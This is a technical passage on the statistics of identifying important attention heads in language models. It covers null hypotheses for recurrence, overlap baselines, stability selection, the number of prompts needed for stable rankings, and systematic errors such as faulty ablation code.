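Suppose that each run's top 20 were a random draw from all 1,024 heads. A given head would make each list with probability a = 20/1,024, or about 2%. If the runs are independent, the number of lists it makes in ten runs, X, has a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ c) = Σ_{x=c}^{10} C(10, x) a^x (1 − a)^(10−x).

Multiplying this probability by 1,024 gives the expected number of heads that appear at least c times. Each list has only 20 places, so the heads' counts aren't independent, but expected values add up regardless. In ten random lists, about 16 heads would appear at least twice, 0.8 at least three times and 0.03 at least four times. If 16 heads recur in two or more of ten runs, that is about as many as random lists would produce.

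For L14H10, P(X ≥ 6) is about 1 in 90 million. That would be the right p-value if the researcher had chosen L14H10 before the first run. Usually, though, the researcher picks out heads with high counts afterward, and any of the 1,024 heads could have reached a high count by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of heads, giving 0.00001 here. This corrected value equals the number of heads expected to reach that count by chance, which is an upper bound on the probability that at least one does. After correction, a head needs at least four appearances to be significant at the usual 5% level.

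This calculation fails if the runs draw their prompts from one small pool. Counts of four or five then become much more common than the binomial formula predicts.

### Heads that rank high for generic reasons

This test is easy to pass because it assumes that all 1,024 heads are equally likely to reach the top, which hardly anyone believes. Some heads have large outputs on any text, and in many tasks the heads that change the answer sit in a particular range of layers. Suppose that, for reasons like these, every ranking places the same 256 heads first, in random order. Each of them then has a probability of 20/256, or 7.8%, of making a given list. About ten heads would appear at least three times by chance, compared with 0.8 when all heads are equally likely.

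A head can be favoured even if its average effect is zero. Suppose all true effects are zero and the errors are normally distributed, but the scores of 64 heads vary four times as much from run to run as those of the others. Those 64 heads will take about 16 of the 20 places in each list, and one or two of them will appear in at least six of ten lists. Those one or two would be significant in a test against uniform chance.

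A fairer comparison keeps whatever preference the rankings have for certain layers, and asks whether the same heads recur within a layer. Let H be the number of heads per layer, and let k_rℓ be the number of heads from layer ℓ in the top 20 of run r. The layer-matched null hypothesis is that every set of k_rℓ heads from that layer was equally likely, independently in each run. Head h in layer ℓ then makes list r with probability

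k_rℓ / H,

and its total count is the sum of ten independent yes-or-no outcomes with these probabilities. If the layer supplies the same number k_ℓ each time, the count is binomial with probability k_ℓ/H. Adding up the tail probabilities of all the heads gives the expected number that reach a given count, which again serves as the Bonferroni-corrected p-value.

If layers 12 to 16 each supply four heads to every top 20, each of their 160 heads has a 4/32, or 12.5%, chance of making a given list. The table gives the expected number of heads that reach each count under the three assumptions.

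| Appearances in ten runs | Any of 1,024 heads | Same 256 heads | Four from each of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| At least 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 19 |
| At least 4 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| At least 5 | 0.0007 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| At least 6 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.08 |

With the layers matched, L14H10's six appearances have a corrected p-value of 0.08, and it would need seven to reach the 5% level. Changing the comparison turned the same data from overwhelming evidence into inconclusive evidence, so a p-value for recurrence means little unless the researcher defines "random".

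When the layer counts vary between runs, simulation is easier than the formula. The researcher shuffles the head indices within each layer, separately for each run, and records the highest count that any head reaches. The p-value is the share of several thousand repeats in which this maximum is six or more, and it already corrects for searching all the heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a similar layer-stratified permutation test, alongside the uniform one, to test overlap between two tasks rather than recurrence across runs.

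Agreement about layers is poor evidence of agreement about heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selected heads for each of 32 arithmetic word problems. In a control condition that patched in random activations, the sets chosen by two selection criteria had a mean Jaccard index of 0.075 for exact heads and 0.424 for the layers that contained them. Part of that gap arises because a model has far fewer layers than heads, so even random sets of heads will overlap more by layer.

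With layer matching, if a layer has only eight heads and supplies four of them to each list, each head would appear in half the lists by chance, so the test will miss all but the most regular heads. Layer matching also doesn't control for other generic reasons that heads recur, including the noisy scores described above if the noisy heads share layers with quieter ones. A more direct check is to compare how often each head is selected on the task with how often it is selected on unrelated prompts.

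Sometimes the overlap is so large that the choice of baseline hardly matters. Pandere and colleagues found that each base model and its instruction-tuned version shared eight or nine of their top ten heads, and compared this with random draws from the whole model. At least 81% of the shared heads were in the upper half of the network, so draws from the upper half alone would have been fairer. That would roughly double the expected overlap, but it would still be less than one head.

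### An overlap test on single prompts

A study of how abilities appear during training offers a worked case with real heads. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used Pythia-410M, a model whose developers trained it from several random starting points and saved copies throughout. The task was to complete the second copy of a repeated string. For each prompt, the procedure was:

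1. Find the first saved copy of the model that gets the answer right, and the copy just before it.
2. For one head at a time, replace the attention weights in the earlier copy with those from the later one, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer.
3. Discard heads that have moved towards attending to the first token from every position. Such "attention sinks" often ranked high but looked uninformative.
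4. Keep the 16 remaining heads with the largest change.

They then compared the sets for different prompts by intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. Their random baseline is K/(2N − K), where K = 16 and N is the number of heads left after step 3. Two random sets of K heads share K²/N heads on average, and substituting this into the Jaccard formula gives (K²/N)/(2K − K²/N), which simplifies to K/(2N − K).

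| Training run | Shared heads | Jaccard index | Random baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.455 | 0.060 | 7.6 |
| Seed 1 | 5 | 0.185 | 0.031 | 6.0 |
| Seed 4 | 8 | 0.333 | 0.054 | 6.2 |
| Seed 5 | 7 | 0.280 | 0.073 | 3.8 |
| Seed 6 | 4 | 0.143 | 0.039 | 3.6 |
| Seed 7 | 4 | 0.143 | 0.034 | 4.2 |
| Seed 9 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 1.4 |
| Average | 6 | 0.229 | 0.048 | 4.7 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that most of the models use many of the same heads for different prompts. The default run and seed 4 support this well, but seed 9 doesn't, because two random sets would share at least two heads more than 40% of the time. The evidence for each model is also limited. The number of shared heads and the total number of distinct heads add up to 32 for every model, as they would if each figure came from a single pair of prompts.

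It was right to remove the sinks from the baseline as well as from the rankings. The baselines imply that between about 120 and 270 of the model's 384 heads remained. A baseline computed from all 384 would have been 0.021, making the average overlap look 11 times as high as chance instead of about five. The baseline still assumes that all remaining heads are equally likely to rank highly, though, so some of the overlap could occur because high-ranking heads are concentrated in certain layers.

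Similar ratios can come from different amounts of overlap. Seeds 1 and 4 have almost the same ratio, although the sets share five heads in seed 1 and eight in seed 4, because seed 1 has more heads left after the filter and so a lower baseline. Kuncheva's index does distinguish them, at about 0.27 for seed 1 and 0.44 for seed 4. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* has the same problem. It compares top sets of about √N heads out of N. Two random sets of that size would share about one head, so the ratio of observed to chance overlap can go as high as √N. The paper therefore also reports the plain fraction of heads shared.

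### Stability selection

Unlike the binomial test, which needs many separate sets of prompts, stability selection works with a single pool. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced the method for choosing variables in statistical models. To apply it to heads, a researcher could draw 40 prompts at random from a pool of 80, rank all the heads on them and record the top 20, then repeat this about 100 times, drawing from the full pool each time. The researcher would then keep the heads selected in at least a fraction t of the draws, with t set to 0.9, for example.

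Researchers tested stability selection on data from 115 samples of a bacterium, with 4,088 genes as possible predictors of vitamin production. They kept six genes intact and shuffled the values of all the others between samples, so that any shuffled gene selected was a known false positive. A standard method with its usual tuning selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, and all six did in a version that also randomised the selection method.

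The main attraction is a limit on the expected number of false selections, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2t − 1)p),

where q is the average number of variables that each subsample selects and p is the number available. For q = 20, p = 1,024 and t = 0.9, this is 400/(0.8 × 1,024) = 0.49. At a threshold of 0.6 it is nearly 2.

The subsamples overlap heavily, so one can't treat them as independent runs. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, use pairs of subsamples to get round this, and their argument is short enough to give in full:

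1. Split the pool at random into two halves. If the prompts are independent, so are the halves. A head that makes the list on one half with probability s makes it on both with probability s².
2. Repeat the split many times. A head that makes a share t of all the lists misses a share 1 − t. Each miss can spoil only one split, so the head makes both lists in at least 2t − 1 of the splits.
3. The share of splits in which it makes both lists has an average value of s². By Markov's inequality, it reaches 2t − 1 with probability at most s²/(2t − 1).
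4. If no noise head has s above q/p, then the sum of s² over the noise heads is at most (q/p) × q. Dividing by 2t − 1 gives the bound.

This version holds for any number of splits, whereas the original theorem assumed the use of every possible subsample. With one split and t = 1, the bound is q²/p = 0.39, which is the number of heads that two random top-20 sets share on average. With 50 splits and t = 0.9, a mild assumption about the shape of the distribution in step 3 lowers the bound from 0.49 to about 0.17.

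The original theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws, that the method does no worse than guessing, and that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that the method does not favour some of them over others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would like, though their bound worked well on real data. For attention heads, exchangeability is the same assumption as the uniform null hypothesis. If the ranking favours noise heads in certain layers, some of them have s well above q/p, and step 4 fails.

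Shah and Samworth drop the assumption by changing what counts as an error. They bound the expected number of selected variables whose selection probability s is at most some value θ, whether or not those variables are noise. With θ = q/p, the bound is still 0.49, but it covers only heads that would make the list less than 2% of the time. For heads that would make it up to a quarter of the time, the bound rises to 0.25 × 20/0.8, or about six heads. These are worst-case limits, and the actual number of errors is usually much lower.

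Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a selection "false" when the variable's true coefficient in a statistical model is zero. A variable can have a nonzero coefficient merely because it correlates with a cause that the model leaves out, so a "false" selection in this literature has nothing to do with causation. Heads don't have coefficients, and few of them have an ablation effect of exactly zero, so Shah and Samworth's definition suits them better. By that definition, a head that always attends to names is a correct selection when the score is attention to names, even if removing the head never changes an answer.

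## How many examples a stable ranking needs

L14H10 appeared in six of ten top-20 lists when each list came from eight prompts. With 80 prompts per list, it might appear in all ten or in none. The number of prompts needed for a stable ranking depends on how far apart the heads' true effects are and how much their scores vary from prompt to prompt.

### Two heads in the wrong order

Suppose head A has a higher population importance than head B, by a gap δ, and a probe run scores both on the same n prompts. On each prompt, subtract B's score from A's. These paired differences have mean δ and standard deviation σ_D, so their average over n independent prompts has mean δ and standard deviation σ_D/√n. The run ranks B above A whenever that average falls below zero. If the average is roughly normal, this happens with probability

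P(wrong order) = Φ(−δ√n / σ_D),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses σ_D = 0.10 nats.

| Prompts | Gap of 0.01 nats | Gap of 0.02 nats | Gap of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39% | 29% | 8% |
| 32 | 29% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 13% | 1.2% | almost 0 |

Solving for n gives n = (zσ_D/δ)², where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. A gap of 0.02 nats needs 68 prompts, and half that gap needs four times as many.

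The number of prompts needed depends on σ_D, the standard deviation of the difference between the two heads' scores, which is often smaller than the heads' separate deviations suggest. If each head's score has a standard deviation of 0.10, σ_D is 0.14 when the scores are uncorrelated but only 0.10 when their correlation is 0.5. Scoring the heads on different prompts removes that correlation, which in this example doubles the number of prompts needed.

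The formula fails when a few prompts produce enormous scores, which is common when the score is a ratio. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) describes a head score that divides attention to a relevant document by attention to irrelevant ones, so the score becomes enormous when attention to the irrelevant documents is near zero. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in a measure of how badly a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. The measure reached 20 on one prompt, although most prompts from that template had low values, and the extreme values usually came from prompts where the behaviour in the denominator was close to zero. Patching scores have the same weakness when they divide each prompt's change by that prompt's own clean–corrupted gap. Dividing the average change by the average gap is safer.

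### A head at the cut

More prompts don't make every head's place in the top 20 stable. Suppose the heads at ranks 20 and 21 have equal true effects, and the effects of all other heads are far from theirs. One of the two will take the last place in each top-20 list. The difference between their averages has mean zero however many prompts a run uses, so each head takes that place half the time.

More prompts narrow the range of true effects for which a head makes some lists and misses others. If the cut is fixed and a head's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats across prompts, the head makes between 5% and 95% of the lists when its true effect is within 0.058 nats of the cut with 8 prompts, or within 0.015 nats with 128. In practice, the stability of the list depends on how many heads fall in that range.

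*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* selected the eight heads whose attention best picked out relevant documents. The selections from two independent draws of 1,000 samples still differed by one head on average. The replacement was nearly equivalent to the original head, with a correlation of 0.80 between their scores on individual questions. When the samples came from another subject, such as finance or biomedicine, at least six of the eight heads stayed the same.

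I would not try to eliminate this kind of instability by adding prompts.

 

Two interchangeable heads will keep swapping places, and it is more informative to report both as tied.

### Why the top scores are too high

A ranking also favours heads that score high by chance. Suppose none of the 1,024 heads has any effect, and their scores vary independently from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats. Each head's average over n prompts then has a standard deviation of 0.10/√n. The largest of 1,024 normal draws lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top head has an observed effect of about 0.115 nats at n = 8 and 0.03 nats at n = 128. Even the 20th head appears to have an effect of about 0.073 nats at n = 8.

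This also affects heads with real effects. Suppose one head has a true effect of 0.05 nats and the rest have none. With eight prompts, it exceeds the cutoff of about 0.073 nats in only 26% of runs. In those runs its observed effect averages about 0.09 nats, nearly twice the true value, because it is selected only when its error is large and positive.

Measuring the chosen heads on held-out prompts, as Huang did, removes the bias, because errors on those prompts are independent of the choice. A head with no effect will measure close to zero, and the head with a true effect of 0.05 will average 0.05. The bias returns if the researcher then changes the selection based on the held-out results, for example by dropping the heads that did badly and reporting the held-out averages of the rest.

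### Ten small runs or one large one

Ten runs of eight prompts take as much compute as one run of 80, and the researcher can average all 80 scores for each head either way. Counting top-20 appearances instead discards information. At n = 8 in the example above, heads with true effects of 0.2 and 0.5 nats would both appear in practically every list, so counting appearances can't distinguish them.

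Counting list appearances also makes weaker effects hard to detect. The head with a true effect of 0.05 nats has a 26% chance of making each list. Significance against uniform chance requires appearing in at least four of the ten lists, which this head does 24% of the time. When the 80 prompts are pooled into one average, the same head makes the top 20 more than 99% of the time. Testing that average against zero, with a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads, detects the effect about 70% of the time.

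The loss is smaller but still substantial when comparing two heads. With a gap of 0.02 nats and σ_D = 0.10, pooling 80 prompts gives the wrong order 4% of the time. Counting which head wins more of the ten runs, and tossing a coin for ties, gives the wrong order 8% of the time, about the same as pooling 48 prompts.

Counts do have the advantage that a single unusual prompt has little effect on them. A score of 4 nats on one prompt raises an 80-prompt average by 0.05 nats but can put the head into only one of ten lists. A trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme scores before averaging, gives similar protection and keeps more information. The researcher should therefore save the whole table of scores, with one row per prompt and one column per head, because the scores can't be recovered from the lists.

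### Resampling the prompts at hand

With a single set of n prompts, there are three common ways to estimate how stable the ranking is.

The bootstrap draws n prompts from the set with replacement, ranks the heads on them, and repeats this many times. The average number of distinct prompts in a resample is

n[1 − (1 − 1/n)^n],

which is about 63% of n for large sets. For eight prompts it is 5.3. The resampled averages imitate sampling error fairly well, but they scatter around the original sample's averages, errors included. Take the luckiest of the 1,024 heads with no effect, whose observed average was 0.115 nats. It would make the top 20 in roughly two thirds of bootstrap resamples, compared with 2% of runs on new prompts. A bootstrap selection frequency therefore can't stand in for recurrence on new prompts when n is tiny. Subsamples of the kind that stability selection uses also inherit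 the errors of their pool.

A split-half check divides the prompts into two sets, scores every head on each, and correlates the two columns of averages. The result understates the reliability of the full sample, because each half has only half the prompts. If true effects vary across heads with variance V and each score has error variance σ², the correlation between halves is r = V/(V + 2σ²/n), while the reliability of the full average is V/(V + σ²/n). Eliminating V gives the Spearman–Brown formula,

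ρ = 2r/(1 + r).

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this correction in a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers to individual questions. The correction raised the lowest split-half correlation on one benchmark from 0.60 to 0.75. Not every study applies it, so readers have to check. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses uncorrected correlations, calling head effects reliable when the Spearman correlation between halves is at least 0.6 and unresolvable when it is below 0.3. Corrected to the full sample, those cut-offs are about 0.75 and 0.46. These values are approximate because the derivation of the correction assumes ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations.

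Eight prompts can be split into two halves of four in 35 ways. Averaging over all 35 keeps the result from depending on which split was chosen, but the result still comes from the same eight prompts.

A growing-sample curve plots agreement against sample size n. *HydraHead* (2026) ranked 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B using a growing number of samples and compared each ranking with one from a larger sample. The Spearman correlation levelled off after about six samples, and the researchers then used eight. Eight may be enough for their retrieval task, but such a curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to stability. If the larger sample of N prompts contains the smaller sample of n, their average scores have a correlation of √(n/N) even when every score is noise, which is 0.87 for six prompts out of eight.

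A correlation over all heads is also a poor measure of whether the top heads stay the same. *Characterize Then Distill* ranked 1,600 heads by their effect on a model's choice of medical codes, then repeated this with a shortlist of codes in the prompt instead of the full inventory. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings were only 0.55 to 0.63 for the three kinds of decision, yet 31 or 32 of the top 40 heads were the same, compared with one expected by chance.

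*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) used a better design for circuits in vision transformers, repeating the search at each dataset size and comparing the resulting circuits with each other. The mean Jaccard index kept rising as the dataset grew. To apply this design to heads, one would draw two non-overlapping sets of n prompts, compare their top-20 lists, and repeat this at several values of n. A pilot of 40 prompts allows values of n up to 20.

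### What Méloux and colleagues measured

Méloux and colleagues applied several of these checks to real models, but they ranked edges rather than heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and only 144 heads, and a head can stay important while the important edges into and out of it change, so the figures below don't transfer directly to lists of heads.

Exact causal scores, computed by intervening on each edge, had a standard deviation across inputs of about half their mean. Scores from a gradient approximation had a standard deviation larger than their mean. The approximate scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact ones, but their means were smaller by a larger factor. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 25 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. If it equals the mean, the same precision takes 100 prompts. A score that takes less compute per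 prompt can therefore need more prompts, which offsets some of the compute saved.

The main experiment used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the two-name task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. The procedure started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more until they connected the input to the output. The researchers repeated it on bootstrap resamples, newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits.

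| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Two names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
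| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages don't all cover the same cases, because there were no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement. On the five cases that all three columns share, the averages are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect scores in the last case are trivial, because that circuit was a single edge.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample of data. Their bootstrap column supports this, but it shows much more instability than the column for new datasets. Two bootstrap resamples of n prompts should differ about as much as two fresh samples of n prompts, so something else probably changed. One clue is the circuits' error rate, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For the two Llama models on the task with two names, it was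 0.66 and 0.69 under the bootstrap but 0.15 and 0.22 on new datasets. The study used both a fixed dataset from earlier work and prompts generated by a program. If the bootstrap used the fixed dataset and the other columns used generated prompts, the columns differ in their data as well as in how the data was varied.

### A threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A fixed standard has some value because researchers must measure stability and can't choose a lenient cut-off afterwards. In the bootstrap column above, only the single-edge circuit would pass.

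But the meaning of an index of 0.8 depends on the length of the lists. If two lists of k heads differ by one head, their index is (k − 1)/(k + 1). Lists of 20 can differ by two heads and still pass with 0.82. Lists of eight that differ by one head fail with 0.78, as the lists of retrieval heads chosen from 1,000 samples did on average, even though the replacement head was nearly equivalent. The overlap expected by chance also depends on size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much circuits changed with the method, the prompts and other analytic choices, on a scale derived from the mean Jaccard index where lower is more stable. The circuits scored 0.27, which is hard to interpret without knowing that random circuits of the same size scored 0.42.

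A high index also doesn't show that a circuit performs well. On newly generated datasets, the circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B had an index of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues intervened by adding strong noise to the inputs, the circuits became more stable but performed poorly.

A low index also doesn't show that two circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. Repeated extractions gave different edges even at the same token frequency. But edges found at one frequency also helped at others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their explanation is that a model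 often has several redundant routes, and an algorithm that removes edges one at a time has to keep one of them. Tiny differences in the data can decide which one it keeps. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did find two mechanisms in those models.

As for the 100 resamples, they make the estimate of the index more precise but can't compensate for a small sample.

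I think the index is more useful as a measurement than as a pass mark.

 

A researcher can report it together with the list length, the number of distinct prompts and a random baseline.

### Why the paraphrased circuits agreed

An average index of 0.799 under paraphrasing seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. It is also hard to reconcile with their report that Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. Several differences between the studies may explain the conflict.

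The near-zero overlap came from subject-verb agreement, the one task for which Méloux and colleagues had no paraphrases. The templates for that task differ in more than wording. In "The [noun] from the [nouns]", the prompt and its donor differ in the first noun, while in "The [nouns] that the [noun]" they differ in the last one. The model therefore has to get the noun's number from a different position in each template, which could by itself change which edges are in the circuit. Replacing a few words in a sentence about two people and a gift is a much milder change. For the gift task, Franco and colleagues found that the order of the names affected GPT-2 small's circuits, but they found no clear effect of wording. If the paraphrases kept the names in the same order, one would expect an index of 0.89.

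Averaging may also matter, because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, whereas Méloux and colleagues found one for each dataset. If every paraphrased dataset contained a similar mixture of wordings, each circuit would reflect the same average, and the circuits would agree however much the individual wordings differed. Noise in the single-prompt circuits can't explain the disagreement Wu and colleagues found, since circuits within a group of templates overlapped substantially.

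Circuit size could contribute too. Many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues report have fewer than 30 edges, while one example from Wu and colleagues has a target of 826 edges. If two circuits of 826 edges shared only their top 20 edges, their Jaccard index would be 20/1,632, or about 0.01. If both circuits contained only those 20 edges, the index would be 1. The same pair of templates could therefore look identical in one study and unrelated in the other.

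The published averages don't show which of these differences matters most. Running both designs on the same templates, with circuits of equal size, would show which does. Until then, the figure of 0.799 is weak evidence that a ranking of heads will remain stable when the template changes.

### Choosing n from a pilot run

A pilot run can supply the numbers that the formulas need:

1. Choose the population of prompts, the list length k, and the smallest gap δ worth detecting. The observed gap between ranks 20 and 21 is no guide to δ, because neighbouring ranks in a sorted list of 1,024 heads are always close.
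2. Score all heads on about 40 independent prompts and save the full table. With normal scores, 40 prompts give σ_D to within about 11%, so the resulting n will be off by about 23%. Eight prompts give it only to within 27%, and n could easily be off by half.
3. For pairs of heads near the cut, compute the standard deviation of the paired differences. Use one of the larger values rather than the average, and look for single prompts that dominate it.
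4. Compute n = (zσ_D/δ)². For σ_D = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, n is 68 for a 5% error rate per pair and 135 for 1%.
5. Check the answer against the pilot's split-half correlation. If halves of 20 prompts correlate at r, sets m times as large should correlate at about mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). With r = 0.5, reaching 0.9 takes m = 9, or 180 prompts.
6. Run the main study on new prompts, and set aside more for estimating the chosen heads' effects. With a deviation of 0.10 nats, 100 held-out prompts give a standard error of 0.01.

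The n in step 4 controls the error for one pair of heads, and guaranteeing the whole list takes far more prompts. The condition from Li and colleagues requires every head's error to be less than half the gap at the cut. A Bonferroni calculation gives about 1,650 prompts to meet this condition with 95% probability across 1,024 heads, assuming a gap of 0.02 nats and a deviation of 0.10 per head. Real rankings usually need fewer, because the calculation allows for the worst error in any head, but 68 prompts are clearly too few to guarantee the exact list.

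When the number of runs is limited, adding prompts should take priority over adding donors, because extra prompts average out variation between prompts as well as between donors, while extra donors average out only the latter. Similarly, when the claim covers a whole task, adding templates should take priority over adding prompts.

The researcher should fix the number of prompts in advance. Adding prompts in batches and stopping as soon as L14H10 enters the top 20 makes a chance result more likely, because the ranking is checked after every batch.

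A researcher who can't run the required number of examples can report a less precise ranking, with some heads clearly above the cut, some clearly below it and the rest undecided. For example, if the per-prompt difference between L14H10 and the head at the cut has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, the standard error of the mean difference over 80 prompts is 0.011 nats. L14H10 would be undecided if its average were within about 0.02 nats of the other head's.

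## Stable rankings that pick the wrong heads

More prompts reduce an error only if it varies from prompt to prompt. An error that every run shares stays in the scores however many runs there are. If s_r(h) is the score of head h in run r, then

s_r(h) = μ(h) + b(h) + e_r(h),

where μ(h) is the head's population importance, e_r(h) is sampling error, and b(h) is an error that is the same in every run, such as the effect of a bug. Averaging over runs shrinks e but leaves b untouched, so the ranking settles on the order of μ + b.

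Suppose μ, b and e are uncorrelated across heads, with variances of 1, 8 and 1. Scores from two runs then have a correlation of 0.9, which looks reliable, but each run's scores have a correlation with μ of only 1/√10, or about 0.32. With unlimited prompts, the correlation between runs rises to 1, but the correlation with μ rises only to 0.33. L14H10 could therefore reach the top 20 in all ten runs because its b is large. Testing this requires changing something that all ten runs shared.

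### Code that removes the wrong thing

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers per token, which the layer joins into a list of 768 and multiplies by an output matrix. The faulty code that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after this multiplication instead of before it. After the multiplication, each number is a sum of contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed every head's contribution to one twelfth of the layer's output.

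Huang ran both versions on the task of completing a repeated string of words. Their scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 and differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and again their top five heads did not overlap. The bug is easy to overlook because the faulty code runs without errors and changes the model's output.

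Huang measured stability only for the correct ranking. But the faulty code's ranking must also stabilize as the number of prompts grows, because the code performs the same calculation every time and its scores are also averages over prompts. Repeating the study with that code would therefore never reveal the bug.

An intervention can also fail to happen. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, discarded two experiments for this reason. In one, an analysis step had silently detached the hooks, the pieces of code that intercept and change a head's output. In the other, the function that checked the hooks switched them off before the model began generating text. The results looked the same as those of heads with no effect. In a ranking, the same failure could look like perfect stability, because every head would score exactly zero and sorting code that breaks ties by position would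 return the same 20 heads each time.

Every run may also use the same distorted copy of the model. Researchers often compress a model's weights to four bits per number to save memory. Alam did this, as did Das (2026) for most of the models tested in *Inherited Heads*. Das cites an experiment on GPT-2 in which four-bit precision reduced an algorithm's score for recovering known circuit connections from 0.96 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. That experiment compressed the activations as well as the weights, so compressing only the weights may have a smaller effect. Neither Das nor Alam checked whether the same heads rank high at higher precision.

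### Outcome measures that hide damage or reward it

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right but none of the arithmetic prompts, which asked for sums such as 7 + 12. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so removing a head can't lower it on arithmetic. On copying, most heads will tie, because removing them doesn't change the model's top answer.

Log-probability could still rise or fall on both tasks. The correct word's average log-probability on copying was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44.

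A coarse outcome measure can also exaggerate a head's importance. *Ghost Heads Across Training* applied activation patching to OLMo-3-7B at different stages of training. It measured the effect on greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, and on the model's whole probability distribution. The two measures agreed on most components, but some heads did well at restoring the greedy answer while hardly changing the distribution. The study calls these "ghost heads" and also found them in other model families.

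A stable ranking could pick the wrong heads when two tokens are nearly tied. If the right token has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31, moving 0.01 from the wrong token to the right one reverses the greedy answer. A head that makes this small change would recur on any set of prompts where the two tokens are that close. Ghost heads peaked when the training objective changed and became less common within each phase, although they did not return in a later phase of reinforcement learning. The risk may therefore depend on which saved copy of a model a researcher uses.

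Some outcome measures improve when removing heads damages the model. Alam tested a published method for finding heads responsible for social bias. The prompts ask a model which of two groups is, for example, more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. Removing ten heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the share of unfair answers from 0.708 to 0.582, but the second figure leaves out 25 of the 80 answers, which fitted neither category. Alam rejected the result because the output was broken. Counting those 25 answers as "not unfair" would have lowered the share to about 0.40 and made the removal look more successful.

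### Heads that matter for every task

A head can have a real effect on the task and still be the wrong head to report if it affects everything the model does. Huang's correct ranking illustrates how hard this is to rule out. Its top five heads were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0 (layers are numbered from zero). Removing one of them did an average of 0.412 nats of damage on held-out prompts, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets from those layers, or of 1,000 from the whole model, did as much damage (p = 0.001 for each comparison).

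Three of these heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which need a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each position. These three could supply that information, or they could do some basic processing that every text needs.

To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the top five, which implies that removing one of them also worsened arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. Random sets averaged 0.011, but they varied so much that the p-value was 0.078. Huang committed to a single rerun and ran it with 500 prompts per task instead of 200. The five selected heads still clearly had larger effects on copying than both kinds of random set, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The evidence for GPT-2 small therefore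 reaches only the third of five levels in Huang's ranking of causal claims.

In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), which looks much more specific, but arithmetic is a weak comparison because neither model got a single sum right. A head that helps with every task these models can do might have little effect on one they can't do, and would then seem specific to copying.

Scores that don't use a task at all are especially likely to find general-purpose heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured how many directions a head's output takes across a large set of prompts. If σ_i are the singular values of the matrix that holds these outputs, the score at one point in training is

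PR = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j².

A head that writes the same thing on every prompt scores about 1, and one whose output depends on the content scores higher. Xu ranked the heads by their total score over training. In models with about a billion active parameters, heads in the first two layers that respond to many kinds of content ranked ahead of the induction heads.

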